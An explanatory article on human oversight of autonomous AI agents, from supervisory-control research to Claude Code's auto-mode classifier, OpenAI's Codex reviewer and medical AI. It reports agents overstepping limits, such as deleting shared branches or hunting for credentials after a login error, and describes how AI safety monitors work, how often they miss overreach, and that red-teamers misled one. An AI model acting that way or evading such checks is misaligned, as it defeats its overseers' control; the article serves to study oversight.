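# Human supervision of autonomous AI agents: roles, design, and oversight of risk as well as correctness

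## From operating a system to supervising an agent

Human supervision of AI agents means keeping a person responsible for what an AI system does when it acts on its own. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself. It may search files, run code, send messages or move money, and a single request can set off a long chain of such actions. The supervisor is responsible for the agent's conduct but does not carry out the task. Much of the thinking about this role comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and began with aircraft, chemical plants and undersea robots, decades before language models. Supervision is difficult in practice because nobody can check every action of an agent that takes thousands of them, and an agent that waits for someone to check each one saves very little work.

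Suppliers' invoices at one hypothetical company are paid by an AI agent. When a printing firm sends an invoice for €2,100, the agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, confirms that the goods were delivered, logs in to the company's bank and sends the money. The company's bookkeeper supervises the agent, which she can do from three positions.

If she is *in the loop*, she must approve an action before it takes effect, so the agent fills in the transfer and waits for her to click. If she is *on the loop*, the agent pays without asking while she watches the payments and can halt one. If she is *over the loop*, she does most of her work before the invoice arrives. She sets goals, limits and conditions for escalation (when the agent hands a decision to a person), and afterwards she reads the record and revises them. Her rules might let the agent pay any firm on a list up to €5,000,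 forbid it to change a supplier's bank details, and require it to ask her about the rest. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls this last position anticipatory oversight.

A supervisor can combine these positions. The instruction "Ask me about the rest" puts the bookkeeper back in the loop only for the few odd invoices. Each position also has a weakness. Approving every invoice takes her time. Watching helps only if she notices a bad payment while she can still get the money back. Rules cover only the cases she thought of. Some harms also don't show in any single action. If an agent pays a few euros too much on each of a thousand invoices, she may find nothing wrong with any one of them.

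### The supervisor's five jobs

Engineers faced a version of this problem with undersea robots. An operator on a ship can steer a robot arm on the seabed joint by joint, through murky video, or she can tell a computer what the arm should do and let the computer move it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, with particular attention to the second arrangement, called supervisory control. A supervisor directs an automated process by planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning, instead of operating it.

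Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, divided the supervisor's role into five functions, which Baum and colleagues apply to AI agents. The supervisor *plans* the task and how to do it, away from the running process. She *teaches* the computer the plan, which for an agent means configuring and prompting it. She *monitors* the automatic action for deviations and failures, *intervenes* when she finds one, and *learns* from each run how to improve the next. The bookkeeper plans when she decides what counts as a valid invoice and teaches when she turns that into instructions and account permissions. If she finds at the end of the month that the agent paid a firm twice because the firm sent a reminder, she learns from this by adding a rule about reminders.

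Monitoring and intervening are the only functions performed while the agent is at work, and both suffer as automation grows. The more a process runs by itself, the more close watching defeats the purpose of automating it. Monitoring is also the job people do worst over long periods. Baum and colleagues conclude that supervision shifts mainly to planning and teaching beforehand and to learning afterwards. They also caution that the framework they borrow from Sheridan suited physical systems with a clear ground truth. It is easy to check whether a robot arm has gripped a bolt, but much harder to tell from a screen whether an agent dealt properly with a supplier who disputes a bill.

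Sheridan and Verplank's report also introduced a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still cite. In the simplified form that later authors usually reprint, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The bookkeeper who approves each transfer is working with the agent at level 5. If the agent pays and then notifies her, they are working at level 7.

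A single number leaves out a lot, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Two invoice agents may both be at level 5 because they wait for a click before paying, while one shows the bookkeeper the original invoice and the other shows only its own summary. The bookkeeper using the second agent depends on it for everything she knows about the payment she approves. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do and does not simply take tasks away from them. A scale of how much the computer does cannot show that change. It also leaves out the person over the loop, who wrote the rules, because it describes only how person and computer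 divide a decision.

### Whose decision it is

Designers have to settle who makes the decisions as well as how much the machine does. In a human-centred design, the person makes the decisions and the AI assists, as when a financial adviser picks a client's strategy after reading market analyses from an AI. In a human-supervised design, the AI decides and acts, and a person steps in selectively, as when a video service's software chooses what each viewer sees and staff correct the bad choices.

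The distinction and the substance of both examples come from Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*. Their labels can be confusing, because they call the human-supervised design "human-in-the-loop" and the human-centred one "AI-in-the-loop", whereas "in the loop" as used above means only that a person must approve an action first. They object that researchers call both designs "human-in-the-loop" and then test both by the model's accuracy. That test is reasonable when the model decides, but when a person decides, the test should be how well the person and the model perform together, which a more accurate model may not improve. Natarajan and colleagues do not think one design is right everywhere. They expect automation to work best in well-defined contexts, and they find both designs within most fields. The trade-offs between the two are clearest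 in medicine.

### What automation does to the person watching it

The classic account of why supervision is hard is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper on process plants and flight decks by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The distrusted operators therefore keep the hardest work, and the automation makes them worse at it.

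The operator's skills fade first, because she no longer practices them. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. After a few years of watching a screen, an expert may have become a beginner again. Yet she takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. She also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that feel, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

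Watching is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to do the basic monitoring, and then asked who would notice when the alarm broke. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her most serious irony is that the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it decides well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot check the decisions in real time, and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator's judgement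 adds.

The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) also noted that automation had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

The half-hour figure probably does not apply to supervising AI agents, because it comes from people looking for rare signals on a display, and a bookkeeper who reads through a list of payments is doing something more varied. The loss of skill is more likely to apply. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Similarly, a bookkeeper who paid invoices by hand for ten years will spot a strange one, but a successor who has only ever supervised the agent may not.

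Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, and automatic systems should fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is out of control. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, since their operators get the least practice. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to her own field. By "irony" she meant a solution that makes the problem larger, and they argue that the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation can also do this. An example would be a second approval screen added because people clicked through the first.

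### Trusting the machine too much

A rested and capable supervisor may still accept a wrong answer. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of investigating the matter oneself. Parasuraman and Riley treat this kind of overreliance as misuse of automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to give their attention to something else, so it would be a mistake to call this laziness. If an agent has processed the last 400 invoices correctly, the bookkeeper's time is better spent elsewhere, until the agent gets one wrong. A long run without bad consequences then leads to what psychologists call learned carelessness. People also make the opposite error, overriding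 accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

A judge who first sees a high computer-generated risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that agree with it. Having people form their own view before they see the system's output seems to weaken this effect somewhat, but they like the system less and lose much of the time it saved. When an agent takes hundreds of small steps, it is hard to see how anyone could do this at every step.

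### Correct work and harmful work

So far "going wrong" has covered two different things. Suppose the agent pays the printing firm €2,100, on time and to the right account, but logs in without permission, using the finance director's password, which it found in an old email. The work is correct, because an agent's output or action is correct if it accomplishes the task. A bookkeeper who compares the payment with the invoice will find no problem.

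Risk is the harm an action could cause, weighted by its probability, whether or not the task succeeds. If an action *a* could lead to several harms, each of size *h* and probability *p*, then

risk(*a*) = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …

In an invented example, if using the director's password has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing an account that holds €500,000, the risk is €500, even though the agent paid the invoice correctly. The risk would be the same if the payment had failed, because no term in the formula refers to the task. Money is only a convenient unit here, and for most harms that matter nobody knows *p* precisely.

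In the opposite case, the agent misreads the invoice and prepares a payment of €1,200. The payment system detects that the amount doesn't match the purchase order and blocks the payment. The result is wrong but harmless. A supervisor who looks only for errors will spend time on this one and overlook the password.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) find the same gap in how developers test agents. A common test compares the agent's call to a tool with a reference answer. A match does not show that anyone authorised the action, or even that it had the intended effect. Zhu and Cai want separate checks on success, compliance with policy and important side effects, using evidence other than the model's own account. In the systems they reviewed, evidence that agents can do more things was easier to find than evidence that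 anyone can verify, contain and reverse what agents do. Their review was selective, so it does not show how common the gap is across the field.

### When a supervisor is effective

A company can put someone in any of these positions and still have no real supervision. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, asked what would count as proof. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can reliably do this if and only if she meets four conditions.

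- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only what the paper calls a pseudo-option. How much power she needs depends on the setting: a factory robot needs a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that she can disregard the ranking and report the fault.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about her situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would follow if she did. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
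- **Self-control.** She can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles on which nothing happens.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests involved. A racist who oversees the admissions software has power, knowledge and self-control, and could use all of them to make the outcome worse.

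Philosophers commonly hold that the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so Sterz and colleagues can define an effective supervisor as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. On this account, a supervisor who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a harm was not morally responsible for it, even if her company appointed her mainly to have someone to blame. People in that position seem to sense this. In the experiment that *Don't blame me* (2026) reports, participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had one. This is evidence about how supervisors feel, and it leaves open whether a real choice would make them better at preventing crashes.

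The conditions can also work against each other. A duty to justify her decisions may keep a supervisor attentive, but if she has to file a report every time she overrules the system, she may stop overruling it. A manager who must both hire the best candidates and ensure that the hiring software is fair may find that these duties conflict. Much of this depends on how an employer designs the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into what makes work motivating, links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy, but says that good design cannot stop someone with bad intentions.

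Sterz and colleagues say they deliberately left words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a robot cell and an admissions office need different things. They also don't address how much effectiveness is enough. The conditions are therefore better for identifying what a supervisor lacks than for certifying that she lacks nothing. They are more useful when phrased as plain questions about a particular arrangement. The five questions below are answered for a bookkeeper on the loop who reviews the agent's payments at the end of each day.

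| Question | What it tests | The bookkeeper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who supervises? | Fitting intentions | An employee whose manager also rates her on how fast invoices clear |
| When? | Self-control, and whether there is time to act | At the end of the day, after the agent has paid |
| What do they see? | Epistemic access | Supplier, amount and date |
| What can they change? | Causal power | She can ask the bank to recall a transfer, if it has not yet settled |
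| What do they judge? | Correctness or risk | Whether each payment matches its invoice |

She would catch a payment to the wrong firm, perhaps in time to recover the money, but she would miss the agent's use of a borrowed password every time. A column showing which login the agent used would let her see it, though only hours later. To prevent it, someone would have to restrict the agent's access before the first invoice came in.

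## A coding agent that asked permission for every action

The AI company Anthropic makes a coding agent called Claude Code. A programmer types a request such as "fix the login bug", and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Until August 2026, its default setting kept the programmer in the loop by making the agent wait for the programmer's approval before it ran a command or changed a file, as the invoice agent does before each transfer. A programmer can get hundreds of these prompts in a day, whereas the bookkeeper might get thirty invoices. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

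Claude Code users approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, puts the share at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine requests for approval. It responded by giving most of the approvals to a second AI model. This automated reviewer, called auto mode, became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps would also start in auto mode the next week on Pro, Max and Team. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code itself starts in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

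Whether this was a good trade depends on how well people were reviewing before, and on how well the new reviewer does.

### What people did with the prompts

A single command is hard to judge, and the usual prompt shows it raw, on one line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that this is where the reviewer gets the least information. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. That paper draws on 290 incident reports. In 31 of them, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files, and in 80 the user had let the agent run without asking permission.

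Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. In the 16-person user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three participants read permission prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with Anthropic's figures. For many users, auto mode therefore replaces a setup with no review at all.

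Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is probably part of the explanation, since a plan describes a whole piece of work before the agent starts. But users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch something dangerous.

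The 97% approval rate also doesn't measure how often reviewers miss a dangerous command. Most commands are harmless, and if 10 in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work, so it is poor evidence of growing trust.

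### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Some users had changed how they supervised the agent before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined Claude Code use by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval, with no permission prompts, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops).

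The two trends fit together because someone who approves each step can say no at the next prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in. These users had moved from in the loop to on the loop, and Anthropic reads the extra interruptions as a sign that they were still watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded from the same numbers that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, from 5% to 9% of turns, but 91% of turns still passed without an interruption. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of experience. A person who gets through 750 sessions in a few months is a heavy user who may have worked differently from the start, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

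Why people interrupted the agent matters more than how often they did. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. None of these reasons is clearly about preventing harm, so users seem to have watched mainly for correctness and wasted time. Claude classified the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the sessions by hand.

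The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. But its longest stretches of unattended work were growing. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case an agent oversteps, and most would start such a turn so they could do something else.

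### How auto mode sorts an action

Anthropic tuned auto mode for overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the request but does more than the user would approve, and for honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what its action will affect. In one case adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code) and it started deleting branches on the shared server, though she may have meant only those on her own machine. In another, the agent hit a login error and searched the computer for other credentials, much as the invoice agent used the finance director's password.

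Each action goes through the following steps.

1. Claude Code applies any rule with which a user or administrator has forbidden the action or demanded a prompt for it.
2. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because almost anything could run under them.
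3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Version control, the software that records changes to code, lets the programmer review them later.
4. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a language model that decides whether to block. Its first stage gives a yes or no without any reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
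5. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. This clears most of the false alarms.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are its proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't influence the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an outsider. A separate scanner checks those results and warns the agent. However, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. By August Anthropic had relaxed the restriction a little, for example by including the state of the code repository before commands that could discard unsaved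 work.

The classifier checks whether an action could do damage and whether the user authorised it. It does not check whether the code works, so an agent can write a badly broken program without being blocked.

### What people can set, and when the system returns to them

People still write the rules that the classifier applies, which puts them over the loop. By default, the classifier treats only the working folder and the repository's own remote copies as trusted. An administrator can add the company's servers, storage and internal websites by describing them in plain language, as they would to a new engineer. Anthropic's configuration guide also sets out several kinds of rule, which differ in how easily a user can get past them.

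| Rule | Effect | If the user explicitly asks for the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator's deny rule | Blocks the action before the classifier runs | Still blocked |
| Ask rule | Always brings up a prompt for a person | A person still has to approve |
| Hard denial | The classifier blocks | Still blocked |
| Soft denial | The classifier blocks | Allowed, if the request names the exact action |
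| Allow exception | Cancels a matching soft denial | Allowed |

Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" therefore doesn't authorise it to overwrite the code's shared history, but specifically asking it to overwrite that history does. A developer can't delete the company's soft denials, but she can override one by adding an allow exception. An ask rule matches the opening words of a command, so it can miss the same command written slightly differently. To rule out an action entirely, an administrator has to use a deny rule.

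When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the reason back to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals, or ends the program if the agent is running in the background with nobody to ask. These limits catch an agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions, but they don't help when the classifier lets a harmful action through, because only blocked actions count toward them.

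### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

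The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode stopped it in 937 (89.0%). Auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved in 800 cases, while the tester refused one that auto mode allowed in only 6. Both therefore caught the command in 137 cases, and both missed it in 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

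The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. A programmer whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know they're being evaluated, which could have made the testers more careful than they would normally be. The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous prompt, and the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

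The experiment also favored the classifier. The commands were clearly dangerous, while real overreach often looks like reasonable work taken a step too far. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The company also compared auto mode with its own old prompts, which gave people little information. People might have reviewed commands better with fewer prompts that explained what each command would do, but no group of testers got such prompts.

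Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product, and staff told the developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. But the testers would have had to do more than six times better to match the classifier, and these objections would have to be very strong to explain so large a gap. The result shows that auto mode does better than people who click through prompts, but not how it compares with people who read them.

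Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they could also be misleading about sessions in general if the safety systems flag one mode more readily than the other.

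The company also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in outside material to redirect the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models with the permission checks off, so most of the protection seems to come from the models themselves.

### What the classifier misses

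The experiment used obvious dangers. To test harder cases, Anthropic collected 52 overreaching actions from its employees' real sessions, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also understate the miss rate, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, and so leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

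On 10,000 ordinary actions by employees, the classifier with both stages blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more overreach through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to have its history overwritten.

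Suppose 1,000 actions reach the classifier and 10 are overreaching. The 10 is an assumption, since nobody has published the real proportion.

| Reviewer | Overreaching actions stopped, of 10 | Let through | Harmless actions blocked, of 990 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier, at a 17% miss rate | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Classifier, across the interval | 7 to 9.1 | 0.9 to 3 | 4 |
| Person who catches 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 | Unknown |
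| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In this example, about one block in three is a false alarm. If only one action in 1,000 is overreaching, about four blocks in five are false alarms, and a user who keeps seeing mistaken blocks may start adding exceptions. The table also counts all overreaching actions equally. If the 1.7 that get through delete test files, the user loses an afternoon, but if one of them wipes the live database, blocking the other 8.3 hardly matters. Anthropic says that auto mode can't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. For the research preview, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments.

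### Outside tests

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), had a much worse result. It used 128 requests for server and deployment work in which the user's intention was clear but the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. In the example of 1,000 actions, that would be about eight of the ten, nearly as many as the testers let through. Part of the problem was in step 3, because the agent often made risky changes by editing files inside the project, and the classifier never checks those edits. The requests were ambiguous on purpose, so the 81% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, and Anthropic has since changed the version tested, which was the one available in April. But people often give vague instructions, and Anthropic's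 own analysis of its misses also points to the classifier being bad at working out what a vague request permits.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026), an outside test, runs auto mode's rules with an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of the one Anthropic ships. Its comparison is therefore better evidence about the rules than about Anthropic's classifier.

A classifier could also pass anything doubtful to a person, but the person may then approve it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Another group saw only the 10 actions that a model had passed on to them. These included all 7 overreaching actions, but the group blocked 53.9% of the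 overreach and approved the rest. The actions included reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass, which some participants may have been happy to allow.

Yan's participants, who saw at most 18 prompts, in plain language and about things they understood, also did far better than Anthropic's testers. This suggests that the 13.6% is partly due to Claude Code's prompts. It doesn't prove that better prompts would make manual approval work for programmers, since the tasks and the people were different.

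### OpenAI's reviewer in Codex

OpenAI released a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change.

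*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

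OpenAI's reviewer approved about 99% of requests, compared with the 97% that Anthropic gives for its users. Few people would take the 99% as a sign that the reviewer had stopped paying attention, and the 97% alone is no better evidence that users had. The measure that matters in both cases is the share of dangerous actions caught. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, but this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real cases, because OpenAI wrote its cases for the test.

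Trębacz and colleagues report that they found ways to mislead the reviewer during red-teaming, in which they deliberately tried to make it fail. They also don't offer it as protection against a model that is hiding its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI once kept the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 out of automatic approval as an extra precaution, according to Zac Hall of 9to5Mac.

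### More human review instead

Amazon reportedly took the opposite approach to the risks of AI-written code, requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. This review is very different from the prompts that people were clicking through, because the engineer sees a finished change along with its purpose. That is closer to the plans that users reject 39% of the time than to a raw command. She is also named as the person responsible for the change, and she can judge whether it is correct as well as whether it is safe.

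Automated reviewers seem weakest at judging correctness. In a review experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each judged 2,180 pieces of AI-written code, half of which were wrong. Seven of the models were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. The models had limited information about each piece of code and might do better with more, but none was good enough to serve as the check, so a company that wants to know whether an agent's code is right still needs a person to look at it.

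That person gets tired too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) from coding agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, the rate rose for 65% and fell for the rest. They also put less effort into their comments, which suggests habit more than well-founded trust. The study recommends rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals. Auto mode may add to reviewers' workload. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted it, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. The keenest teams may have adopted it first, which could explain the difference. But if auto mode does increase output, someone has to read the extra changes, and Amazon's rule requires a senior engineer to do it.

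Sign-off also comes after the agent has run its commands, so the engineer can reject the code but can't bring back a database that the agent deleted while writing it. The two checks can be combined, with a classifier checking the commands and a person checking the result. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, divides his work roughly this way. For his own code, he runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode and checks on them when he needs to. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he switches back to interactive mode and checks each review himself.

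## Doctors who decide with AI, and doctors who supervise it

Doctors use AI in human-centred designs, where they make the decisions, and in human-supervised ones, where the AI makes them. Natarajan and colleagues give an example of the human-centred design in which a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury to a patient with diabetes. Steroids can raise blood sugar, so the AI suggests that she reconsider. She may reply that the patient is in acute pain and needs them, or she may change the prescription because the patient hadn't told her about the diabetes. Either way, she has looked at the case herself. In the US state of Utah, by contrast, a company is testing an AI system meant to renew most prescriptions without a doctor seeing them first.

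Natarajan and colleagues think both designs have a place in medicine. They consider drug interaction checks well enough understood to automate, but think general diagnosis needs a doctor in charge. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, extend the comparison to AI agents and expect systems to shift from the human-centred design towards the human-supervised one as agents become able to act. The table combines both papers' points about decisions, measures and failures with the usual consequences for workload, skill and accountability.

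| | Human-centred design | Human-supervised design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The doctor, in every case | The AI in most cases, a doctor in the exceptions |
| Measure of success | Whether patients do better when doctor and AI work together | Whether the AI's decisions are accurate |
| Typical failure | The doctor misreads the AI's advice or relies on it too much | The AI does the wrong thing and nobody steps in |
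| Workload | Small saving, because a doctor still handles every case | Large saving on routine cases |
| Skill | The doctor keeps practising, but with help | The doctor rarely handles a routine case |
| Accountability | The doctor answers for the decision | The company, the named doctor and the regulator may each answer for part of it |

Evidence from colonoscopy casts some doubt on the idea, implied by this comparison, that a human-centred design protects a doctor's skill because she keeps doing the work.

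### Endoscopists who went back to working without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark anything suspicious, but the doctor decides what to remove. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the centres did some examinations with the AI and some without it, depending on the date.

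The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the drop, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined without AI after the software arrived, doctors missed adenomas they would have found a few months earlier.

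These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and were still doing them, so Bainbridge's explanation that skills fade through disuse fits only partly. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something.

But the study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and hurried doctors find less. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' earlier rate without it. Such software usually raises detection in trials, so this suggests a change in the patients or the working conditions, though a loss of skill could also lower the rates both with and without AI. The study followed the doctors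 for no more than three months, so it can't show whether the effect grows, levels off or disappears. It is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, although it is weaker evidence of how much skill they lose.

### An AI that decides how many doctors look

In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested an arrangement that lies between the two designs. An AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans. The AI therefore determined how many radiologists read each scan, but radiologists still made every decision about whether to call a woman back.

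The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the AI arrangement needed 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. The share of women who were called back but did not have cancer was almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% under double reading.

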